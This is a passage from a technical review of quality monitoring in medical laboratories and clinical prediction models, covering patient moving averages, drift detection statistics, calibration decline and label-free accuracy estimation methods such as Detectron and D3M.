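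Truncation can hide part of a fault. If an analyser begins to read too high, more results exceed the upper cut-off and are excluded, which holds the average down. This may help explain results from a small Belgrade laboratory in *Moving average procedures as an additional tool for real-time analytical quality control* (Lukić and Ignjatović, 2022). With creatinine results above 150 μmol/l excluded, detecting a 15% fall took a median of 20 results, but detecting a 15% rise took 86. The position of the alarm limits also affects such differences.

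Choosing the limits involves a compromise. With the sodium limits in the example and 1,000 results a day, chance alone would cause a false alarm roughly every two or three days for a single test on one analyser. Many laboratories therefore base their limits on their own past data. Lukić and Ignjatović used the highest and lowest values that the average reached during a period without known faults. Su and colleagues set their limits so that about one value in 1,000 would fall outside them.

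Such limits can be much wider than in the textbook case. For a 10-result sodium average, van Andel and colleagues initially arrived at limits of 133.4 to 146.1 mmol/l, more than twice as wide as an SD of 3 would give. The average could still detect an error above 5%, or about 7 mmol/l, within 10 results, but a shift of 2 mmol/l would rarely set off an alarm. The detection delay of 32 results therefore applies only if patients vary as little as the example assumes.

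### Counting the patients affected before detection

Laboratories compare settings by their detection delay, counted as the number of patient results affected before the error is detected. The IFCC working group recommends measuring this by adding artificial errors to old results, as Loh, Bietenbeck and colleagues explain in *Recommendation for performance verification of patient-based real-time quality control*. The laboratory takes at least six months of data and sets aside part of it for testing. It adds a fixed error from a chosen result onwards and counts how many results pass before the average crosses a limit. Staff repeat this from many starting points, for errors in both directions, and calculate the mean count.

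In an example from Loh and colleagues, an average of 20 sodium results detected errors of 3 mmol/l after 10, 11 and 7 results. The same limits produced seven false signals in 1,000 unaltered results. They advise laboratories to aim for a detection delay shorter than the number of patients tested between two controls.

The mean or median number of results before detection can hide long delays. *What steps are necessary to implement patient moving average for real-time QC* (van Rossum) gives a calcium example in which a 25-result average detected a 10% rise within 14 results half the time, but took up to 33 results to detect 97.5% of such errors. The count also includes every result the fault affected, even if the error was too small to matter. In the sodium example, with an allowable error of 3 mmol/l and an analyser SD of 1 mmol/l, about 5 of the 32 affected results would be unacceptable.

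LabCorp goes further and holds results until the average has passed its checks. Alex Katayev, its director of clinical science assessment, told Paxton that the company typically waits for a block of 50 patients and reports the first result only if the whole block satisfies every rule. In the sodium example, LabCorp would still be holding the first wrong result when the alarm sounded. If a smaller fault took 90 results to detect, the lab would already have released about 40 of them. Hospitals often cannot wait for 50 patients, but Katayev argued that they can call the ward soon after a suspect result.

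### What happened in three laboratories

Huub van Rossum and Daan van den Broek ran moving averages for ten months at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. They chose ten chemistry and six blood-count tests for which control samples seemed insufficient. After each alarm, staff measured a control, repeated four patient samples and reviewed recent results for another explanation.

Alarms occurred for 0.030% of the calculated averages, about 200 in total or 0.67 a day. Staff found an error above the allowable bias, a limit for systematic shifts that is stricter than the allowable error, in 26% of the alarms they fully investigated. In 13.7% the error also exceeded the allowable error, and 9.2% led to an immediate technical correction. According to van Rossum, two alarms uncovered major problems. After one, the laboratory corrected patients' results, and after the other it took a blood-count analyser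 out of service.

So roughly three in four investigated alarms revealed no error above the stricter limit. Many of the institute's patients are very ill and have abnormal results, which makes averages less effective, according to van Rossum in *Ten-Month Evaluation of the Routine Application of Patient Moving Average*. Van Rossum founded the company that sells the software used to choose the settings.

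The Belgrade laboratory serves only outpatients and performs about 400,000 tests a year. During six months in 2019, it monitored ten chemistry tests and received 17 alarms from 73,059 results, a rate of 0.023%.

| Cause of the alarm | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Unusual results from particular patients | 9 |
| Problem with the sample | 2 |
| Small shift in the analyser | 2 |
| No cause found | 4 |

One of the faulty samples contained saline and the other too much fat. Both analyser shifts affected sodium. The control results had moved by only about half an SD and still passed their rules. Staff recalibrated the analyser and remeasured that day's samples, but no result changed by more than the allowable error of 4 mmol/l.

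Four of the 17 alarms therefore came from a real problem with a sample or the analyser. Lukić and Ignjatović do not regard the nine alarms from unusual patients as false, because they show that the average can detect unusual results. But for a service checking for analyser faults, those nine alarms added work without revealing any.

van Andel and colleagues tested nine candidates at a Dutch university hospital and adopted six. They rejected the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a marker of inflammation, because patients varied so much that the average could not detect even a 40% shift. The average for free thyroxine proved its worth during the COVID-19 pandemic. The laboratory was running fewer of these tests, so each pack of reagent stayed in use longer and results began to drift. The alarm stopped their release about six hours before the next scheduled control, which may have kept up to 80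 wrong results from reaching the record.

These reports do not show how many faults the averages missed, because staff investigated alarms but had less reason to look for faults when there was no alarm. Measuring how many were missed requires a test with known errors.

### When the patients change

An average can also move because the laboratory is testing different people. Suppose patients from a kidney clinic have an average creatinine of 300 μmol/l and everyone else averages 73. The clinic normally supplies 2% of the laboratory's results, but on its busiest day it supplies 6%. The overall average rises by about 9 μmol/l, about as much as a 12% error in the analyser would cause. A longer window does not solve this, because the change in the mix of patients is real and lasts all day.

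The simplest remedy is to leave some patients out. At the Dutch hospital, the calcium check initially raised 22 alarms a month, mostly because of patients from intensive care, emergency, acute medicine and transplantation. Excluding those wards and slightly widening the limits cut this to 0.7 a month. For counts of young red cells, the laboratory excluded babies under one year old. Cervinski's laboratory keeps separate calcium averages for inpatients and outpatients.

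Patients on a ward left out of the average are still partly protected, because a fault in the analyser also shifts the results of the patients who remain in it. But if intensive care is left out, a drug used only there could interfere with a test without affecting the average.

Machine-learning versions are designed to include more patients in the check by predicting what each result should be. Su and colleagues trained a neural network to make this prediction from age, sex, clinic, diagnosis and a baseline value. Their system averages the differences between measured and predicted results, so a high result that the network predicted barely changes the average, but a fault that raises every result still shifts it. *Internal quality control* describes an earlier approach that makes similar adjustments by regression.

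These models need reliable patient information and enough past data. They can also wrongly flag an unfamiliar group of patients as a fault, because the quality of their predictions depends on the records they were trained on.

### The simulations of 2025 and 2026

Su and colleagues compared their neural network with an ordinary exponentially weighted average on six tumour markers. They added errors of 25% and 50% to real results and aimed for a false alarm rate of 0.1% with both methods. The network reduced the average detection delay by 62%. For a constant downward error of 25% in the tumour marker CA19-9, it cut the delay from 102 results to 53.

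Each condition had only ten simulated runs, and only half the differences were statistically significant. Neither method detected a constant upward error of 25% in CA19-9. For one marker, the false alarm rate rose to 0.5% until the researchers widened the limits by hand. The hospital also ran both methods alongside routine work. When delays in spinning a batch of blood samples raised the results for one marker, the network gave a warning a day before the ordinary average did.

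A third method in the comparison first grouped patients by their other tumour markers. Its detection delay was 23% longer than the ordinary average's, so a more complex method does not always detect problems sooner.

Wei and colleagues took 384,730 creatinine results from three identical analysers and added 5.28 μmol/l, about 7% of the average, to the results from one of them. An ordinary hospital-wide patient average raised an alarm on 6.8% of the affected results, barely more than the 6.0% of unaffected ones. They then excluded wards with high creatinine and monitored the ratio between the averages of two analysers. This raised an alarm on 28.8% of affected results, but also on 11.6% of unaffected ones.

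When the error was doubled, the two ratios detected 70% and 75% of affected results, compared with 27% for the ordinary average. The ratios' false positive rates rose to 28% and 32%. Part of that increase came from alarms that continued after the artificial error had ended, because the average still contained affected results. Even so, few laboratories could work with so many alarms. Frequent false alarms may also make the method look faster than it is, since some will occur by chance soon after a fault begins.

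The benefit of excluding wards depended on the alarm limits. Without the ratio, excluding wards increased detection of the smaller error from 6.8% to 15.6% with one set of limits, but detection was only 5.3% with another. The experiment did not test whether the ratio could detect a bad batch of reagent or calibrator, and all three analysers used the same batches. If a bad batch shifts all three equally, the ratio stays the same and the fault goes undetected.

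Yilmaz and colleagues at a Turkish university hospital counted failed delta checks, meaning large changes from a patient's previous result. An increase above 19% scored +1, a comparable decrease scored −1, and any smaller change scored 0. The system added up the scores of the last 20 patients who had an earlier result. If the analyser and patients are stable, increases and decreases should largely cancel out. The method detected a 15% error in creatinine after a median of 34 patients when results were too high and 29 when they were too low. Its sensitivity was 96% and its specificity 86%.

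The researchers set and tested the limits on the same week's results, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Eight of the 55 batches caused a false alarm. Like an ordinary delta check, the method also weakens once patients' earlier results contain the same error.

Simulations can make a method look good by using large errors. Zhaxi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of EWMA, MA, and MQ Under a Unified PBRTQC Framework*, added errors of 10% to 90% to results from six thyroid and clotting tests. Sensitivity was generally at least 85%, with false positive rates below 0.2%. The best moving averages used only three results, which is enough to detect a large error but would be far too few to detect a small one.

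Other reports are more encouraging. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in experimental and clinical in vitro analysis* cites a machine-learning model that cut the number of samples needed to detect a critical bias from about 600 to 20. It adds that researchers have only recently begun to compare such models directly with conventional methods. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* describes a study that built models with data from eight hospitals and tested them in three others. This is a stronger design than that of the single-hospital studies, although the errors the models had to detect were also simulated.

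Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Application and insights on patient-based real-time quality control* that at Peking Union Medical College Hospital a much simpler statistic, the daily positivity rate for a thyroid antibody, revealed a faulty batch of reagent that the control samples had missed. A laboratory can check whether a change in disease caused such a shift by retesting the same samples with another batch.

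### Small laboratories and the work of setting up

A laboratory with few samples may wait a long time for an average to respond. Katayev told Paxton that the method cannot work at very small volumes. The Belgrade laboratory measured sodium in about 39 patients a day, so collecting the 32 results in the earlier example would take most of a working day.

Lukić and Ignjatović answer that a small laboratory can use short windows if its patients are similar to one another. For albumin, which the laboratory tested about 20 times a day, the moving average detected a 10% error after a median of 7 results. *Optimizing moving average control procedures for small-volume laboratories* had earlier addressed the choice of settings, and *Integrating moving average control procedures into the risk-based quality control plan* combines the averages with control samples. The reply covers only part of the objection,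 because the laboratory chose the ten tests on which its averages performed best. Even among those tests, detecting a 1% upward error in sodium could take up to 180 results, or more than four working days.

Setting up the averages takes considerable work because the laboratory has to choose the patients, cut-offs, statistic, window and limits for each test. Westgard argues that laboratories unwilling to spend 15 to 30 minutes checking their ordinary control rules are unlikely to spend days or weeks on this. He cites a survey of 21 American academic laboratories in which three were interested in patient-based control and one had tried it but not found it useful.

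Software problems can also disrupt the monitoring of patient averages. At Lurie Children's Hospital in Chicago, the server could not hold the historical data that staff needed to investigate alarms, so they saved screenshots. A Windows upgrade was then incompatible with the middleware, and the hospital had to switch the averages off.

van Rossum replies that the work is an investment. Simulation software has replaced much of the trial and error, and after two years his own system needed little attention. The Dutch university hospital used the same software with a full year of data. It still had to adjust the settings of all six tests it adopted during a year's evaluation, because they gave too many false alarms.

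### Replacing control samples or adding to them

The strongest case for replacement comes from LabCorp. Katayev told Paxton that the company had cut its use of control material by 75% to 80% and its repeat testing by about half, saving millions of dollars a year. He expected patient-based control to become the industry standard. These are the company's own figures, from laboratories with exceptionally high volumes that can hold results until a block has passed.

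Westgard expects laboratories to run controls less often but seldom to stop using them. An analyser needs checking before the first patient sample of the day, when there is no current patient average. After an alarm, staff also need controls to help tell a fault from a change in the patients being tested, and the Dutch and Serbian laboratories all used them for this. Westgard and van Rossum both have businesses that give them a commercial interest in this question.

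A patient average also detects only changes in results. If a calibrator is already wrong when the laboratory sets its limits, the average will look normal. A laboratory in that position could have missed the HbA1c bias in England. Staff can also hide a slow drift if they keep resetting the target to match recent results. An independent control can expose such a bias.

Most users outside LabCorp treat patient averages as a supplement to quality controls. Lukić and Ignjatović explicitly reject using them as a replacement, and *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* describes them as useful for some tests but not mandatory. The Netherlands Cancer Institute's laboratory added them where controls were weakest, such as for tests that lacked stable control material, had a history of sudden faults or showed differences between reagent batches.

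## Watching clinical prediction models for drift, since 2017

Patient averages track one test at a time, whereas a clinical prediction model combines many inputs, such as age, drugs and blood results, into one estimate, for example a 12% risk of kidney injury during a hospital stay. Developers fit the model to past patients and then usually leave it unchanged. If the patients or the hospital's practices change, its estimates can become wrong even though the code is the same and the computer is working properly.

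Most of these models advise clinicians and do not release results themselves. But software that clears scans has the same weakness, because developers also fit it to past cases.

### How an unchanged model goes wrong

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift. In the table, X is the patient information given to the model, Y is whether the patient has the disease, and P(Y | X) is the probability of disease given that information.

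| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of patients, P(X) | The risk for given findings, P(Y \| X) | A model built on elderly patients is now used for younger ones |
| Label shift | The frequency of disease, P(Y) | How sick and healthy patients look, P(X \| Y) | An outbreak makes the disease more common |
| Concept shift | The risk for given findings, P(Y \| X) | The mix of patients, P(X) | A new guideline changes which patients count as having the disease |

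Covariate shift would do no harm if the model estimated risk correctly for every kind of patient. But a model built on data from few young patients may estimate their risk poorly.

Label shift makes the estimates wrong in a predictable way. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which then moves to a hospital where 20% do. The correct risk for each patient follows from:

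new odds = old odds × (new odds of disease overall / old odds of disease overall)

The overall odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25. A patient whose findings used to mean a 30% risk now has a 49% risk, but the model still estimates 30%. Every patient's odds change by the same factor, so the model ranks patients as well as before.

Real events often combine these shifts. COVID-19 changed who came to hospital, how common pneumonia was and what a given set of findings meant.

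A supplier can also change the model without telling the hospital. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists silent updates by suppliers as a separate type of failure, although it is a general classification and not a clinical study. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, a large language model, answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because such models can vary their answers even without an update.

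A hospital can detect a software update by running the same stored cases every day and comparing the outputs with the original ones. The stored cases serve as a control sample, and the Mayo Clinic's leukaemia laboratory does something similar with its test file. This check detects none of the three shifts, because the stored cases never change. Records of safety events may not reveal a harmful update, because they are incompletely linked to software updates, according to *From model failure to system harm*.

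### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The simplest alarm compares recent patients with a reference group, usually the patients on whom the developers built or tested the model. The population stability index, which lenders use to monitor credit scores, does this for one input at a time. Staff divide the reference patients into groups, find the share of recent patients in each group, and calculate:

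index = sum of (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

Suppose a hospital divides its reference patients into four equal age groups and later sees more old people.

| Age | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| 50 to 64 | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| 65 to 76 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 77 and over | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
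| Total | | | 0.133 |

A common threshold for an alarm is 0.2, so this change would not trigger one. If the youngest group fell to 10% and the oldest rose to 45%, the index would reach 0.27.

Small samples raise the index by chance. When nothing has changed, it averages roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of recent patients. With ten groups and 50 patients, that is 0.18. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 inputs and no real change. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 people a day, on 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200.

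A two-sample test takes sample size into account. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the example, 75% of reference patients but only 60% of recent ones are 76 or younger, a gap of 15 percentage points. Against a very large reference group, that gap is statistically significant at the 5% level with about 82 recent patients. With 8,200, a gap of 1.5 points is also significant, although it would rarely affect anyone's care.

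Testing more inputs produces more false alarms. If a hospital tests 20 independent inputs every day at the 5% level, it should expect one false alarm a day. A stricter threshold for each input reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect. Singh reports that this correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed tables give identical counts with and without it.

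### Charts of the model's output

A hospital can also monitor the model's outputs. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, the British simulation of chest X-ray monitoring, used a cumulative sum chart for each finding. Researchers first used the patient's age and sex to estimate how likely the software was to report the finding on each image. The chart then accumulated evidence that the odds of a positive report had doubled or halved.

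For a halving, the score starts at zero and never falls below it. If p is the expected probability of a positive report, each image changes the score by:

positive report: ln(0.5 / (1 − 0.5p))

negative report: ln(1 / (1 − 0.5p))

When p is 10%, a negative report adds 0.05 and a positive one subtracts 0.64. Positive reports at the expected rate keep bringing the score back down, but if the odds halve, it rises. With an alarm limit of 3, the chart would detect the halving after about 150 images on average and give a false alarm about once every 1,200 images.

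The FAMOS researchers instead used simulations to set each limit so that the chance of a false alarm was about 5%. They found that the outputs of two commercial products were stable for most findings. They did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so it is unclear which of the few signals they did find were false alarms. They could not analyse inputs or outputs at the second hospital group because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and they extracted it too late. A look-back would also be limited by how long the platform keeps raw data.

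Output charts share the ambiguity of the positivity rate, and adjusting for age and sex removes only part of it.

### Calibration and the kidney-injury models

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can check the estimates themselves for discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the model's ability to rank patients by risk. Its usual measure, the AUROC or c-statistic, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event received a higher score than one who did not. Calibration is the agreement between estimated and actual risk. To chart it, staff group patients by estimated risk and count the events in each group. If 1,000 patients had an estimated risk of 10%, about 100 should have the event. A count of 70 is more than three standard errors below the expected count, which suggests that the model overestimates risk.

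Davis, Lasko and colleagues drew wide attention to the distinction between discrimination and calibration in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They built seven models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven kept their discrimination but increasingly overestimated risk. The overestimation stayed small in the random forest and neural network but grew larger in the regression models.

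According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the c-statistic stayed around 0.75 while the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If only that frequency had changed, a patient with an estimated risk of 20% would have had a true risk of about 16.5%. Davis and colleagues linked the falling rate to the overestimation of risk, but they also found changes in the relationship between the inputs and kidney injury, which affected some models more than others.

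The same article describes a larger error in EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland, average estimated mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011 while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so the estimate went from 1.4 to 2.7 times the actual rate.

Davis and colleagues concluded that hospitals should update models when performance changes quickly, not only on an annual or twice-yearly schedule. That requires timely outcome data, which are easier to obtain for kidney injury in hospital than for a cancer missed on an X-ray.

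### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from a widely used sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. Between the third week before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and the third week after, the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

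The University of Michigan switched off the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been false or reflected sicker patients. They point out that hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, which left a sicker group of patients. Even correct alerts might have prompted the wrong response, because hospitals had designed their procedures for bacterial sepsis.

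Nurses noticed this change because alerts interrupted their work. A model that began to miss sepsis would have produced fewer alerts, and probably fewer complaints.

### Do drift and performance move together?

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. A neural network reduced each image to 512 numbers, and a classifier scored it for 14 findings. The researchers then compared an earlier and a later set of images using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test that measures whether images resemble others from their own period more than those from the other period. Randomly reshuffling images between the periods shows how large a difference chance could produce.

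The combined image and output test detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the average AUROC hardly changed. In artificial shifts, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. With 4,000 images per set, the test detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it detected no increase of any size tested. A small hospital could need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

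Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as performance. But because the AUROC stayed flat, the drift that set off the alarm may have done little harm. The data are not enough to tell, because the AUROC was an average over 14 findings, none of which was COVID-19, and scores for individual findings changed more than the averages did. Software also extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic could have affected those too.

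Drift did accompany worse performance in *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a study of software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected sudden changes in the X-ray machine's manufacturer and in patients' ages, and the AUROC fell in every new test set. Whether input drift signals worse performance therefore depends on the model and the change. Many experiments also use changes that a person would notice immediately. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, for instance, simulated a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays.

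### Results from 2025 and 2026

Clalit Health Services in Israel used a model to choose patients for follow-up by nurses, and had a monitor in live use. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 the monitor detected a real shift in the values of lactate dehydrogenase, a blood test. Staff later reran the model with and without a correction, and the account suggests that the shift mattered little because the input had little weight. The paper does not give the number of false alarms.

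In a simulation reported in *KAISEN* (2026), a monitor checked patients in windows of 1,200 and detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after an average of about 3,000 patients. It also gave 27 false alarms, so about 40% of its alarms were false. All 27 came from one of three randomly drawn cohorts, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The same threshold made the monitor too sensitive for one cohort and not sensitive enough for another. In a second experiment, a higher threshold eliminated false alarms but increased the average detection delay from 1.25 windows to 5.25.

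Two other studies retrospectively examined models in routine use. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems for 18 to 24 months without changes to the models. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower value means high estimates are too high and low ones too low.

| System | AUROC: validation, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first 6 months, later | Usual wait for the outcome |
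|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Risk from CT or MRI | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

In the first two systems, calibration had clearly worsened while the AUROC was still close to its original value. Missing inputs and late data were more strongly associated with the decline than changes in patients' demographics. A hospital can count missing inputs without waiting for outcomes, but the study does not show how many false alarms such a count would cause. An association in four systems from one organisation also does not prove that missing data caused the decline.

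In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a Veterans Affairs score that ranks more than 5 million people by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Among the top tenth, the share who had such an event fell from 18.3% for 2016 scores to 14.3% for 2020 scores, while the score's AUROC remained stable.

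Most of that fall probably happened because events became rarer. The share of all veterans with an event dropped from 3.76% to 2.97%. At first, 48.4% of the veterans who had an event were in the score's top tenth. If that percentage had stayed the same, the event rate in the top tenth would have fallen to 14.4%, which is almost exactly what happened. This may explain why removing inputs that had shifted did not reduce the drift. A chart of the score's output would not have revealed the drift, because a percentile ranking always puts about 10% of people in the top tenth.

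### Harmful change with normal inputs

Clalit's alarm illustrates a change in inputs that did little harm. It is more dangerous when a model starts to fail without a change in inputs. Under pure concept shift, the mix of patients stays the same, so a fixed model also produces the same mix of outputs. No comparison of inputs or outputs can detect the failure, however many patients it includes. For example, if the software classifies X-rays of a new form of a disease as normal, and that form is rare enough to leave the overall mix of images almost unchanged, the service will release false negatives without an alarm.

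Hospitals can make input alarms more useful by giving more weight to inputs that strongly affect the estimate, or by rerunning the model as Clalit did. Kore and colleagues suggest using an alarm to trigger a new performance test. For automated release, that could mean re-examining a random sample of recent negatives. A service also needs some routine audits, because it will miss concept shift if it audits only after an alarm. Methods that estimate accuracy without outcomes are meant to reduce the auditing needed, but they rely on assumptions about which kind of shift has occurred.

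### When a correct warning looks wrong

Outcomes can also be misleading, because clinicians act on predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Of the 900 unflagged patients, 25 also deteriorate. Doctors treat all the flagged patients and prevent 30 of the 50 deteriorations.

| | Without treatment | As recorded after treatment |
|---|---|---|
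| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 25 of 900 | 25 of 900 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 67% | 44% |

Thirty correct warnings now count as false alarms, although the model has not become worse. It appears less accurate as the treatment becomes more effective. If developers retrain it on these records, it may assign the flagged patients a lower risk and stop warning about them, and the preventable deteriorations could return.

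ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation of this problem using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. Models that predicted death or kidney injury could impair their own performance. They could also impair other models, because treatment prompted by one model changes the records another relies on. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a heart-attack model, also warns that using the model can reduce its measured performance.

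The most direct remedy is to hide the predictions for a random group of patients and observe what happens to them. This gives a fair measurement, but patients can die because their warnings were hidden. It takes about 96 flagged patients to estimate, within 10 percentage points, the true share who deteriorate. In the example, hiding their warnings would allow about 29 deteriorations that treatment could have prevented. Hospitals can avoid this harm by running a model silently before they start to use it, but that doesn't detect later drift.

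A hospital can also record who received treatment and why, then estimate statistically what would have happened without it. The estimate will be wrong if doctors treated the sickest patients for reasons missing from the record. Counting treatment as an event is simpler, but in the example it would make all 100 warnings look correct. Another check is to measure calibration among patients just below the alert threshold, since the model prompted no action for them. This reveals little about the patients at highest risk.

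With automated release of normal results, the distortion runs the other way, because verification bias makes the software look more accurate than it is.

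## Estimating accuracy when the truth is not known, since 2019

A service that releases normal results gets few reference diagnoses for them, but its software produces a score for every case. Since about 2019, machine-learning researchers have tried to detect falling accuracy from unreviewed cases alone. If this worked, a service that releases 2,000 normal results a day could check its accuracy the same evening using all of them, rather than the 20 that a 1% audit would re-examine.

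### Adding up the stated risks

The simplest method uses the model's own probabilities. If a model gives each of 500 cleared patients a 0.2% risk of disease, it should have missed one of them. For any group:

expected misses = sum of the stated risks of the cleared cases

If a model's stated risks are accurate, their sum over the cleared cases estimates how many patients with the disease it missed, and their sum over the flagged cases estimates the true positives. If a model clears 1,000 cases at an average risk of 0.2%, it should miss about 2 patients. If it also flags 100 patients at an average risk of 60%, about 60 of them should have the disease. Its estimated sensitivity is then 60 out of 62, or 97%.

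This estimate can account for a change in the mix of patients. Suppose 800 of the cleared patients have a stated risk of 0.1% and 200 have a stated risk of 0.6%. If the next 1,000 cleared patients include 600 in the higher-risk group, the expected number of misses rises from 2 to 4. The new estimate holds as long as the stated risks are still accurate.

If the probabilities have become wrong, the 1,000 cleared cases could contain 20 misses while the estimated number stays at 2. The true sensitivity is then 60 out of 80, or 75%, but the estimated sensitivity is still 97%. Adding more unreviewed cases does not help, because the calculation never uses an actual diagnosis. Reviewers who re-read a random 150 of the cleared cases would find at least two misses 83% of the time if there were 20, and only 2% of the time if there were 2, assuming they recognise every miss.

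Smaller changes also make the estimate wrong. If a disease became twice as common, as in the earlier sepsis example, the model would miss about 4.5 patients per 1,000 cleared, but the estimate would stay close to 2. The estimate relies on the model's stated risks, and in the studies of deployed models described earlier, these often became wrong while the models still ranked patients well. A service can check the stated risks against reviewed cases, but it would need about 4,000 cases to reliably detect that a true risk had risen from 0.2% to 0.4%.

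### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

Methods that don't add up risks can have the same weakness. Suppose two hospitals use the same software and receive identical sets of X-rays. At each, the software clears 1,000 images, 20 of which show the same kind of faint spot. At the first hospital, 18 of the spots are old scars and 2 are cancers. At the second, all 20 are cancers.

A monitoring program receives the images and the software's outputs but no diagnoses, so it receives the same data from both hospitals and calculates the same result. If it uses random numbers, its chance of raising an alarm is still the same at both. If it gives a false alarm at the first hospital no more than 5% of the time, it will detect the failure at the second no more than 5% of the time.

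By the same reasoning, no estimate of the number of misses can be right at both hospitals. An estimate of 2 is right at the first hospital but wrong by 18 at the second. An estimate of 11 is wrong by 9 at both, and any other estimate is wrong by more than 9 at one of them.

Real hospitals never receive identical images, but the argument holds whenever the differences between their images do not indicate which hospital has more cancer. In 2022, Saurabh Garg and colleagues proved the related result that, without assumptions about the change, estimating a model's accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible model.

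Every method therefore has to assume something about how the inputs relate to the truth. Adding up risks assumes that the stated probabilities stay correct for current patients. Dolin and colleagues point out that hospitals typically cannot verify that the relation between findings and diagnoses is unchanged without testing it explicitly, and such a test needs reference diagnoses.

### Thresholds on confidence

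Garg and colleagues proposed a method that does not require the software's probabilities to be correct. Suppose the software was wrong on 100 of 2,000 cases with known diagnoses from the original population, or 5%. Staff sort these cases by the software's confidence and find the value below which 100 of them fall, for example 0.70. They then count the new, unreviewed cases below 0.70. If 80 of 1,000 fall below it, the estimated error rate is 8%.

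The method requires only that the share of low-confidence cases stay equal to the share of cases the software got wrong, even if they are not the same cases. It can therefore work even if the confidence values are all too high. It adds the assumption that a rise in errors produces an equal rise in low-confidence cases.

That assumption fails when the software gives high confidence scores to wrong answers. If it classifies a new form of a disease as normal with high confidence, it will miss more cases but the estimated error rate will not change. Its confidence scores may also fall without an increase in errors, for example after a hospital replaces its scanner, and the estimate will then be too high.

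Rare errors also make the threshold unstable. Among 10,000 reviewed cleared cases with a miss rate of 0.2%, only about 20 are misses, so the threshold depends on the 20 cases with the lowest confidence. Another sample of the same size could by chance contain 12 or 30 misses, which would move the threshold and change every later estimate.

### Disagreement between models

A third approach compares several models. If two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. When they disagree on 40 of 1,000 cases, they have made at least 40 errors between them, so at least one model is wrong on 20 or more. Disagreements give only a minimum number of errors, because both models can be wrong on cases where they agree.

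For monitoring, researchers compare models that performed equally well on the original patients. These models usually agree on familiar cases because the training data largely determines the answer. They may disagree on unfamiliar cases, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer there. In 2019 Yu and Aizawa trained a network with two output layers to disagree on unfamiliar images. In 2023 Ginsberg and colleagues published Detectron, which retrains models to disagree with the deployed one on new cases while matching it on the training data. A hospital that uses Detectron therefore needs continued access to the training data, which may include other hospitals' patient records.

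Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, or D3M, avoids this requirement. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe three stages:

1. **Training.** The developers train a neural network on cases with known diagnoses. Its last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score. The average prediction is the model's official answer.
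2. **Calibration.** The program draws a batch of cases from the original population that it did not use for training. It samples 5,000 alternative sets of answers and records the highest share of cases on which any set disagrees with the official answers. It repeats this for 1,000 batches.
3. **Monitoring.** The program calculates the same maximum for a batch of new, unreviewed cases. It raises an alarm if the result reaches the top 10% of the calibration values.

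For one set of alternative answers, the calculation is:

disagreement = number of cases where the alternative answer differs from the official one / number of cases in the batch

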